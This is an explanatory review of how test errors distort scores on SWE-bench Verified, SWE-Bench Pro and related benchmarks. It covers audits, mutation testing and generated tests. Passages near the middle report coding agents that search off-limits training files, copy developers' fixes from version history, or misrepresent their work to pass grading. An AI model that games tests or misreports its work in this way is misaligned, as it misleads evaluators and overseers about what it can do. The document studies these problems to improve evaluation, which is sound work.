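SWE-Bench+ attributes the acceptance of some patches to weak tests. These patches were incorrect, incomplete or changed different files from the reference fix, and they made up 31.08% of accepted patches. When they and the patches with leaked solutions were excluded, the score of SWE-Agent with GPT-4 fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

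Weak tests account for about 3.4 points of that 8.5-point fall. Out of 2,294 tasks, the number counted as solved fell from 286 to 91 after the correction. Of the 195 tasks removed, 78 had weak tests, 82 had leaked solutions, and 35 had logs that did not confirm that all the tests had passed.

Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. A patch in a different file from the developers' patch isn't necessarily wrong, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which some correct patches changed different places from the developers' own. One of the examples of an incorrect fix looks correct. The issue asked Django to let programmers go through an ordered set backwards, and Django stores the set's items as the keys of a dictionary. The reference patch reverses the dictionary and the agent's patch reverses its keys, and Aleithan and colleagues conclude that the outputs differ. But reversing a dictionary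 in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so both patches should return the same items, and a test run on both would have shown whether they do.

The same agent had 112 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers judged 25 of them (22%) incorrect or incomplete. OpenAI had hired 93 developers to screen the tasks in that subset, but the developers were mainly looking for unclear issues and tests that reject valid fixes.

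### Running all the developers' tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix. Wang and colleagues ran all the test files on 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. To rule out random failures, they ran each such test 20 more times on the reference patch. They ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces.

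Of the 877 patches, 68 failed (7.8%). The agents' scores fell by 5.2, 4.6 and 3.8 percentage points, or 4.5 on average. The scores fell by less than the share of wrong patches because the agents had initially solved only 53% to 62% of the tasks.

One of the 68 was a CodeStory patch that changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. It passed the benchmark's tests but failed an older test of the decoding function, apparently because encoding and decoding no longer used the same format.

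This estimate is the most reliable because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, the reference patch passes them, and the result doesn't depend on a model's or a researcher's opinion of the patch. A benchmark could also run all of these tests without writing new ones, although that takes longer. But the tests can't reveal errors the developers didn't think to test for, so 7.8% is probably too low.

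### What the figure of 29.6% means

To look for errors that the developers' tests had missed, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It works in four steps:

1. Run the developers' tests and record which functions call the code that either patch changed.
2. Choose up to ten of the functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
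3. Give a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. Run each test 20 times with each patch, and discard those with unstable results.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. All the developers' tests together had missed 215 of these.

Later papers sometimes quote this figure as the share of wrong patches. In *Probe to Generate*, the conference paper on PROBE, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite Wang and colleagues and write that 29.6% of plausible patches "are behaviorally incorrect". Wang and colleagues report only that these patches behave differently from the reference patch in at least one test. *What's in a Benchmark?* accurately cites the same study for the 7.8% that failed the developers' tests, but omits the errors that PatchDiff helped to find.

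Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand to see how many of the differences were errors. They judged 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the issue but broke something else. CodeStory's SymPy patch, for example, accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Six fixed only part of the problem. One was for OPTICS, a tool in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that crashed when users gave a certain setting as a fraction. The patch missed some of the faulty code, so certain fractions still caused an error. Three made unnecessary changes that did harm, and two contained plain mistakes, such as trying to catch an error type the code never defined.

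In two of the four correct patches, the difference came from a change in the reference patch that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the generated test used input the program was not meant to handle.

Most of the undecided cases are undecided because the issue doesn't specify what should happen. In one, saving a figure to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because of the figure's canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving, so a reloaded figure has none, while the reference patch keeps the canvas available after reloading. Both patches stop the crash, and the issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure needs a canvas.

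If the sample is typical of all 260 patches, the share of wrong patches is

(22/77 × 260 + 23) ÷ 877 ≈ 11%,

where the 23 are patches that failed the developers' tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff's. This would mean that the agents' scores were about 6 points too high. With only 77 patches in the sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 14%. That range also assumes that none of the undecided patches are wrong. If they all were, the same calculation would give 31%. Wu and colleagues prefer to report the raw counts without extrapolating, which seems wise when two-thirds of the sample has no verdict.

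### UTBoost and its two counts of weak tasks

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new tests for the benchmark. (Boxi Yu also led the later SWE-ABS.) The model picked the files, then the functions, then the lines where the tests belonged, and made 61 attempts at writing them. The team ran the new tests on the reference patch and on the patches that the benchmark had accepted. If the reference patch and an agent's patch behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were at fault.

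One such task, from the plotting library seaborn, was to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, every point with a missing value lacked both its horizontal and vertical values. A patch by an IBM agent passed this test but stopped with an error when a point lacked only one of them. The reference patch skips any point that lacks either value.

The researchers found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug fixes. Some tasks are in both sets, so 36 different tasks were affected. The new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) on the 26 Verified tasks and 170 of 599 (28.4%) on the 23 Lite tasks. These rates cover only tasks with insufficient tests, so they can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 7.8%, which covers every task the agents had passed.

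Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the script that reads the test logs. Some of Django's tests print their name on one line and a comment with the result on the next, and the script recorded the comment as the test's name. Correcting this changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, nearly half of the 169 that the correction and the new tests exposed together.

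UTBoost exposed weak tests in 26 Verified tasks, using the patches of agents on the leaderboard in December 2024. In their later paper, Yu, Cao and colleagues credit it with strengthening only 10 tasks, because they count those where UTBoost's tests reject at least one accepted patch from the 30 best agents at the end of 2025. The oldest of those 30 agents dates from May 2025, so none of them were in the earlier group.

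On the other 16 tasks, the newer agents probably avoided the particular mistakes that UTBoost's tests catch, so their results don't show that the original tests for those tasks were good. Li and colleagues criticise UTBoost because it can find a weak test only after an agent's wrong patch has passed it. UTBoost also can't examine a task that no agent has passed, which ruled out about 18% of SWE-bench Verified.

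How each team ran UTBoost may matter too. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it rejected 129 patches from ten agents, more than the 105 that Yu, Cao and colleagues counted from thirty agents.

### Why the estimates differ

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review patches by five models, including 265 that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the tests.

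The table sets this beside the other results.

| Source | Accepted patches examined | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, one agent, full SWE-bench | Three researchers reading the code | 31.1% suspect because of weak tests |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, three agents, Verified | All the developers' tests | 7.8% wrong |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Any difference from the reference patch | 29.6% different |
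| Wang and colleagues | The same 877, with 77 read by hand | Two researchers, with test results | About 11% wrong |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | New tests, reviewed by two researchers | 15.7% wrong |
| Li and colleagues | Ten agents, Verified | Tests based on surviving mutants | 5% to 12% wrong, depending on the agent |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, thirty agents, Verified | Tests based on the reference patch and wrong fixes | 19.8% wrong |
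| METR | 265, five models, three projects | Project maintainers | About half not fit to merge |

The rates of wrong patches differ partly because the studies checked different patches. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved one task in eight on the full benchmark, which includes many badly described tasks, while the three agents Wang and colleagues studied each solved more than half of a cleaner set.

But the three results from Wang and colleagues range from 7.8% to 29.6%, even though they come from the same 877 patches. The choice of tests and the definition of an error alone can therefore produce almost the whole spread.

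Test generators find more differences when they are designed to look for them. Wang and colleagues tried two general-purpose generators on 133 of the patches, and neither exposed any differences, partly because they often failed to produce a working test. PatchDiff, which uses both patches to generate tests, exposed differences in 56.

Someone then has to decide which differences are errors. SWE-ABS and PROBE mostly use the reference patch and a language model to decide, although people checked samples of the results. Wang and colleagues checked whether the issue called for the behaviour, and often could not tell. More reviewers might not have helped. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

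METR had maintainers, who know their projects best, judge the patches. They could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, for breaking other code or for poor code quality. METR's result therefore counts a working patch with poor style against the agent, while the other results do not, so "half" is not an estimate of how many patches were wrong.

About one in ten accepted patches from late-2024 agents on SWE-bench Verified was wrong, and the true share may be considerably higher. SWE-ABS reports a rate of 19.8% for 2025 agents, but it used stronger tests, some of which may reject correct patches, so the problem hasn't necessarily grown.

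### Effects on rankings

Wrong patches inflated some agents' scores more than others, so UTBoost's corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues quote these results as percentages but swap the two leaderboards. Before the corrections, Amazon's agent led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Afterward, seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's no longer counted as correct, which left the two agents tied at 53.6%.

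How much a ranking changes depends on how close the scores were. The 30 agents that SWE-ABS reshuffled had started within 8.4 points of each other. Yu, Cao and colleagues also regraded 29 models that worked only through a command line, whose original scores ranged from 8% to 74%. None of these moved by more than three places, even though many lost 15 points or more. Weak tests can therefore overstate a model's ability and still rank it correctly against much better or worse models.

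The definition of an error also affects how agents compare. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points on the original tests. Running all the developers' tests reduced the lead to 6.4 points, and removing every patch that differs from the reference reduced it to 2.2. Most of the drop to 2.2 comes from patches that nobody has shown to be wrong.

### Training on weak tests

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that received the most reward more likely. If the reward is for passing the tests, a patch that wrongly gives free shipping from 40 gets the same reward as the correct patch, so training can't favour the correct one. If the wrong patch is also easier to write, the model may learn to produce more like it.

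Yu, Cao and colleagues found that agents' wrong patches often handle the obvious case and neglect the rest. They suggest that rewards for passing tests encourage this. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, so it is unclear how much this happens in practice. Testing it would require training one model on the original tests and another on the strengthened ones, then comparing their patches. They list using strengthened tests as a training signal as future work.

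There is better evidence that agents look for shortcuts during training. Luo and colleagues cite a report by DeepSeek that its agents searched off-limits parts of the training environment for answers. In response, DeepSeek restricted access to files and the network. Better tests would not have solved that problem, because an agent that finds the right answer can pass any test.

### Correct code that the agent copied

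The 82 patches that Aleithan and colleagues set aside for leaked solutions raise the same difficulty. In one SymPy issue, the bug report included the exact code for the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the issue or its comments contained the solution for 37 of the agent's 112 accepted patches. The agent could have copied these solutions, but their presence doesn't prove that it did, and a solution in the comments helps only an agent that can see them.

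If an agent copies a correct fix, the fix will pass the fail-to-pass tests, the tests based on mutants and any other fair test of the final code. But it is poor evidence that the agent could have solved the problem alone. To detect copying, someone has to examine how the agent worked.

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models read the records of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and look for passes that the agent had not earned. A run counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves and agreed on 31. The models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

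The highest violation rates were on SWE-Bench Pro. Among the passed tasks that Luo and colleagues compared, the share with a violation rose from about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.7 to nearly three-quarters for Claude Fable 5, then fell to about a tenth for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to about two-thirds for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the violations involved the project's version history, where the developers' fix was still available.

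The newest models also passed fewer tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had used a shortcut on 12 of those 13. This explains only a little of the fall in the shortcut rate, because the rate still dropped from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. The runs also differed in agents' access to the internet and the version history, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to copy. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

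## Tests that reject correct fixes

Stricter tests catch more wrong patches, but a test can be so strict that only one patch passes. Suppose the shipping task had a single test that compares the submitted code with the reference patch, character by character. The base code and every wrong fix would fail, so the test would satisfy both reverse checks. But it would also reject every correct patch whose text differs from the reference, including the one that checks for "more than 49".

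Mutation testing gives one small warning that the test rejects correct fixes. The test rejects all five mutants in the earlier table, including "free above 49", which behaves exactly like the correct fix. A tester who had already marked that mutant as equivalent would notice the problem, but one who only counted rejections would report a perfect score.

Developers don't write tests like that, but their tests often depend on some detail of their own patch. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example from waagent, a program whose help message left out one of its options. The developers' patch made the function that prints the message also return the text, and the only test that decides the grade checks the returned text. A language model auditing the task added the missing option to the printed message. This made the option appear, as the issue asked, but the patch scored zero.

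Language models also write over-strict tests. In SWEPatchTest, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected about half of the correct patches. They also rejected 88.57% of the wrong ones, the highest rate of any model tested. On tasks from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, its tests rejected 96.82% of wrong patches but accepted only 34.26% of correct ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

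OpenAI had three engineers review each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, partly to remove tests that reject correct fixes. In February 2026 it went back to 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

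The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In the shipping example, a test that imports the constant `FREE_FROM` is narrow. If the developers had also corrected the gift-wrapping price in the same patch, a test of that price would be wide.

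OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, which includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue was a request for pyreverse to show type hints, which indicate what kind of value a Python variable should hold. The developers wrote a function called `get_annotation` to do this, and their test file imports it, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams show type hints and still fail on the import, which is another case of the error2pass fault.

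The example of a wide test involves `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also dealt with two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The task description mentions only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

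The fail-to-pass procedure can't catch either fault, since the base code fails both sets of tests and the reference patch passes them.

OpenAI states that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct submissions, but the narrow and wide tests in its breakdown account for only 54.3%, and OpenAI doesn't describe the rest. The 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. That is already well above the 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

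Some models passed these tests anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. A narrow test can therefore reward a model for having memorized the developers' patch. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores both for this reason and because of the flawed tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

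### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted five months. After the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

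- Agents with access to each project ran tests and studied the failed attempts, repeating the work several times. A researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict" and reclassified the problem of wide tests as "underspecified prompts". It also added two categories, one of which is misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an Open Library task whose description called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

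The other new category is low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, while the engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4% (about 69 tasks). This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

The engineers' 34.1% could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. It could also be too high. OpenAI describes no comparison group of cleared tasks, so it is hard to know how many ordinary tasks the same engineers would have called broken.

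Outsiders can't settle this from the published results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI released its findings without the labels for individual tasks. With the labels, anyone could recalculate the models' scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish such audit results and any hidden requirements in its tests.

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the July audit. The project page lists an earlier repair, from 9 February, in which the maintainers removed some tests they had included by mistake and some outdated ones, such as tests that required the year to be 2025.

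### Why failed tasks reveal strict tests

Neither audit shows whether false rejects are more common than false accepts. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks whose tests reject nearly every correct fix, and ten whose tests accept nearly anything. A good model will fail the first ten and pass the second ten. An auditor who looks only at the failures will find the ten overly strict sets of tests and none of the weak ones.

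The February audit was less likely to include tasks with weak tests, because o3 was more likely to solve them every time, which would have kept them out of the sample. The July filter was less one-sided because it included a review of the tests, which found some with low coverage. But its evidence also included records of failed attempts, which don't capture wrong patches that pass.

The studies that counted wrong patches had the opposite bias. UTBoost, PROBE and SWE-ABS regraded only patches that the original tests had accepted, so they could not find correct patches that those tests had rejected.

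Datacurve, a startup, checked both passing and failing patches for 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests wrongly accepted 8.5% and wrongly rejected 24%. These are probably shares of all attempts, because they add up to roughly the 32% error rate the article also gives. If so, the tests wrongly rejected patches almost three times as often as they wrongly accepted them.

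That is only weak evidence, because thirty tasks is a small sample regardless of how many attempts each one gets, and no person checked the language model's verdicts. Datacurve was also launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. SWE-ABS points the other way, since its new tests lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro by about 16 points, roughly twice Datacurve's figure for false accepts. However, it used only tasks that some agent had passed, and its tests may have been too strict.

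### An audit that loosened the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined every task in both benchmarks, whether or not models had solved it. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. They checked this method on 206 tasks with known answers, where it flagged 89% of those that people had already found too strict and 4% of those that seemed fine.

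The two models flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 30 best agents on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests and regraded the agents' failed patches.

Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests without seeing any agent's patch. Each loosened suite still had to fail on the base code and pass on both the reference patch and the patches that had passed before. One Django task was to restore a length limit on the username box of a login form. The original test required Django to store the limit as the number 255. The loosened test checks for the limit in the finished web page, where the number and the text "255" produce the same result. Of the 23 patches that had failed before, 22 passed it.

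Across all the flagged tasks, 1,331 of 2,186 failed patches (61%) passed the loosened tests. Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks. The researchers read some of these patches and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

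The 61% therefore probably includes some wrong patches. If all 1,331 were correct, each agent would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 accepted patches from a similar group of 30 agents. Neither total is a count of proven errors, but together they suggest that tests on SWE-bench Verified often reject correct patches and often accept wrong ones, and that these errors partly cancel out in the scores.

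### How the two errors distort a score

The earlier formula for a reported score, *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*, shows what happens when builders trade one error for the other. Take a hypothetical set of lenient tests that accepts 20% of wrong patches and rejects 5% of correct ones. The builders make the tests stricter, and they now accept only 5% of wrong patches but reject 25% of correct ones.

| Truly correct patches | Score with the lenient tests | Score with the strict tests |
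|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | 26% |
| 60% | 65% | 47% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 68% |

For the weakest model, the strict tests are more accurate: they are off by 4 points, compared with 12.5 for the lenient tests. For the strongest model, the strict tests are off by 22 points and the lenient ones by 2.5. So a change that makes a benchmark more accurate while models are weak can make it less accurate once they improve. With the strict tests, even a perfect model scores only 75%, and researchers may mistake that ceiling for a limit on what models can do.

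The models still come out in the right order because the formula uses the same error rates for all of them, but in practice the rates can differ. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of tasks, and both are graded with the strict tests. The first was not trained on the developers' patches and scores 61%. The second has memorized enough of the developers' names and messages that the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches, and it scores 77%, a 16-point lead due entirely to memorization.

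### Ways to let correct alternatives pass

PROBE's check on rewritten versions of the reference patch takes little work because a model can rewrite the patch, but the rewrites keep the developers' larger decisions. A rewritten Pylint patch would probably still contain a function called `get_annotation`, and a rewritten waagent patch would still return the help text, so both tests would pass the check.

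A second solution, written from scratch, can expose more. Someone who solved the pyreverse issue without seeing the reference patch would probably choose another function name and hit the import error. FrontierCode requires such a solution for every task, but the person who writes it knows the reference solution and may repeat some of its choices. One solution is also a small sample. If a test rejects a quarter of correct solutions, a single alternative has a 25% chance of revealing the problem, while five independent ones have a 76% chance.

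Aggarwal and Hu explain that an agent's failed patch does not by itself show that a test rejects correct fixes, because the patch may be wrong. Before the patch can serve as an alternative correct fix, someone has to compare it with the issue, which is written in ordinary language. It is easier to show that a test is too weak, because one clearly wrong patch that passes is enough.

Builders can also remove the test details that only the reference patch satisfies, as Yu and colleagues did by hand for 53 tasks, but they risk removing too much. Another Pylint issue was a request to stop storing the program's data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The developers' test instead requires the folder for temporary cached files, and none of the 30 best agents passed it. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test accepts almost any full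 path that contains the name "pylint". All 30 failed patches now pass, including one that uses the location named in the issue. But a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, although nothing in the issue supports that location. The loosened test had met all their conditions, none of which involved a deliberately wrong fix.

SWE-Bench Pro states the required names in the task, which would have fixed the pyreverse task, but both audits still found a large share of Pro's tasks too strict or otherwise broken. A list of names doesn't help if the tests also check an unstated message or value, and the added text can be wrong, as with the two spaces in Open Library. Adding this text also makes the tasks less like real work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) criticises a Pro task about adding Google Books to Open Library. The instructions for that task are 6,008 characters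 long and mention about 39 names from the code.

FrontierCode instead changes the tests to fit the submission, which Lu and colleagues call adaptive grading. For complex tasks, a tool named mutagent uses a language model to make small edits to the tests, or to the submitted program, so that names and wording match. The tests then run as usual. If a shipping patch calls its constant `THRESHOLD`, mutagent could change the import in the test from `FREE_FROM` to `THRESHOLD` and leave the check at 50 unchanged. In Senior SWE-Bench, an agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that adapt to each submission.

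Adaptive grading can go wrong if the model changes something that matters. Given a patch that still charges 5 on an order of 50, it might treat the fee as a detail and change the expected value to 5. Edits to the submitted program are riskier still, because they could fix the bug. The tests also differ slightly between submissions, and the same submission might get different edits on a second run. Reverse checks on the original tests are weak evidence about the edited ones, so a careful grader would have to repeat them after each edit, on the base code and on wrong fixes that use the submission's names. Lu and colleagues give an overall error figure for FrontierCode but not one for mutagent alone.

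## Applying the same checks to tests that models write

Coding agents usually write tests along with their patches, and some benchmarks now grade those tests too. These benchmarks run each test on the base code, on the reference patch and sometimes on a collection of wrong fixes.

### When the tests repeat the code's mistakes

Suppose an agent misreads the shipping issue as saying that orders of 40 or more should ship free. It writes code that does this, then two tests that check that shipping costs 0 for an order of 40 and 5 for an order of 39. Both tests pass, because the same misunderstanding produced the code and the tests. An agent can also produce such tests by copying its code's output into them as the expected values, which is one of the mistakes on Beck's list. Either way, a pass shows only that the code still does what it did when the agent wrote the test.

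Poor tests do more damage when a model uses them to choose between its own patches. MiniMax's *M2.1*, a post about one of the Chinese AI company's models, describes this problem in an earlier model, M1. M1 wrote several fixes for each issue and used its own tests to pick one. Badly designed training rewards had led it to write overly simple tests, so it picked many wrong fixes.

### SWT-Bench: failing on the base code and passing on the fix

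A test that copies its author's mistake should fail on a correct program that somebody else wrote. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea by changing the SWE-bench task so that the model receives the issue and the base code and writes tests instead of a fix. The scripts run those tests on the base code with and without the reference patch. The model succeeds if at least one of its tests goes from fail to pass and none fails on the patched code.

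The agent that misread the shipping issue would not succeed, because the correct fix charges 5 on an order of 40. A suite with the tests at 50 and 49 would succeed even though the test at 49 passes both with and without the fix, because the rule needs only one test that changes from fail to pass.

Mündler and colleagues left out 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, mostly because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably on the reference patch. They ran their main experiments with GPT-4 on a subset of 276 issues. The table gives the share of issues on which each method met the base-code check alone and the share on which it met the full rule. LIBRO generates several tests and picks the one whose error best matches the issue.

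| Method | At least one test fails on the base code | Full rule met |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, standard patch format | 38.8% | 3.6% |
| Aider (agent) | 57.6% | 12.7% |
| LIBRO | 60.1% | 14.1% |
| SWE-agent | 48.2% | 15.9% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 46.4% | 18.5% |

Failing on the base code was easy, since even a test with a syntax error or an undefined variable fails. Even for the best method, three-fifths of the issues that passed the base-code check failed the full rule. Ranking the methods by the base-code check alone would also have put them in the wrong order, with LIBRO first and the best version of SWE-agent second to last.

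Scores have risen a lot since. MiniMax reports 80.7% for GPT-5.2, 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 79.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, though these may not come from the same subset of issues. Its own models improved from 32.8% for M2 to 69.3% for M2.1, which it trained on many test-writing examples. Microsoft's *Test Generation* applies the same rule to AL, a language for business software. The best agent, GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6, averages 60.4% but succeeds in all five attempts on only 37.6% of the tasks.

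Mündler and colleagues also tested the effect of showing the model a patch before it writes the tests. On 172 issues, GPT-4 met the full rule 8.1% of the time with no patch and 10.5% with one, whether the patch was correct or wrong. The wrong patches did no visible harm, but the experiment could easily have missed harm because success rates were very low and GPT-4 could not run its tests on the patch and adjust them until they passed, as an agent would with its own code.

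In another experiment, SWE-agent wrote both fixes and tests, and Mündler and colleagues kept only the fixes that passed all of its tests, even if none of those tests had failed on the base code. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share before filtering. But the filter kept only a fifth of the correct fixes.

### FrontierCode's reverse-classical criterion

The FrontierCode benchmark, which assesses whether a maintainer would merge a patch, also grades the tests the agent writes. A "classical" criterion passes when the benchmark's tests pass on the agent's code. The "reverse-classical" criterion runs the agent's own tests on the base code and passes when they fail. Lu and colleagues describe it as an automatic check that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test.

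A test that fails on the base code and passes on the fix does not necessarily detect the bug. Suppose an agent fixes the shipping bug correctly and defines the constant `FREE_FROM` in its fix. The table shows the results of four tests the agent might submit, each run on the base code, on the base code with a stub that only defines the constant, and on the agent's fix.

| Agent's test | Base code | Base code with stub | Agent's fix |
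|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 | fail | fail | pass |
| 1 equals 2 | fail | fail | fail |
| Imports `FREE_FROM`, asserts nothing | error | pass | pass |
| 49 gives 5 | pass | pass | pass |

The reverse-classical criterion uses only the first column of results, so any of the first three tests would satisfy it. A second run on the fixed code, where the tests must pass, would expose the test that always fails. Lu and colleagues don't list this second run in the criterion, although FrontierCode has another criterion that runs shell commands and could include it.

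The second run doesn't catch the import test either. To catch it, the grader has to require a failed assertion on the base code, or add the stub and require the tests to still fail. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests from issue reports, uses a third method. It reviews the issue, the test and the run's result together, and accepts the test only if the failure matches the issue. An error about a missing constant doesn't match a complaint about shipping fees, so a careful review would reject the import test. This method can also catch a test that fails on an irrelevant assertion, but only if the reviewer reads the issue correctly.

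The test at 49 is useful, but it passes on the base code. A criterion that requires every test to fail there would penalise the agent for including it. If only one test has to fail, the agent can meet the criterion with one good test and any number of empty ones.

The result also depends on whose fix the second run uses. If it uses the agent's own patch, the test from the agent that misread the threshold as 40 would fail on the base code and pass on the fix, because the base code charges 5 on an order of 40 and the agent's code charges 0. The test would fail on the reference patch, exposing the mistake. But an agent that adds a feature chooses its own names, and its tests may fail on the reference patch only because the developers chose different ones. A grader could use both patches and check by hand any test that passes on the agent's patch and fails on the reference.

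### SWE-Mutation: adding wrong fixes

Tests can pass both runs and still accept most wrong fixes. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, therefore built a benchmark that runs model-written tests on wrong fixes as well. It has 2,636 of them, which they call mutants. Of these, 1,664 belong to the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the other 972 to 300 tasks in nine other languages. Claude Sonnet 4 produced them in four steps:

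1. **Locate.** A program finds the files that the reference patch changed and traces which parts of them the fail-to-pass tests run.
2. **Mutate.** The model introduces a mistake into the correct code. It chooses from five groups of common mistakes, such as swapping two parameters, getting a boundary wrong, or failing to reset stored data.
3. **Judge.** The mutant must change only those files, compile, and fail at least one of the developers' fail-to-pass tests. Otherwise the model revises it.
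4. **Select.** A model writes ten test suites for the task. Sun and colleagues rank the mutants by how many suites they evade, and keep the top half, provided that they evade more than three.

PROBE and SWE-ABS looked for wrong fixes that pass the developers' tests. Sun and colleagues instead need wrong fixes that fail the developers' tests but tend to pass model-written ones. There is little doubt that these mutants are wrong, because each fails a test that the reference patch passes.

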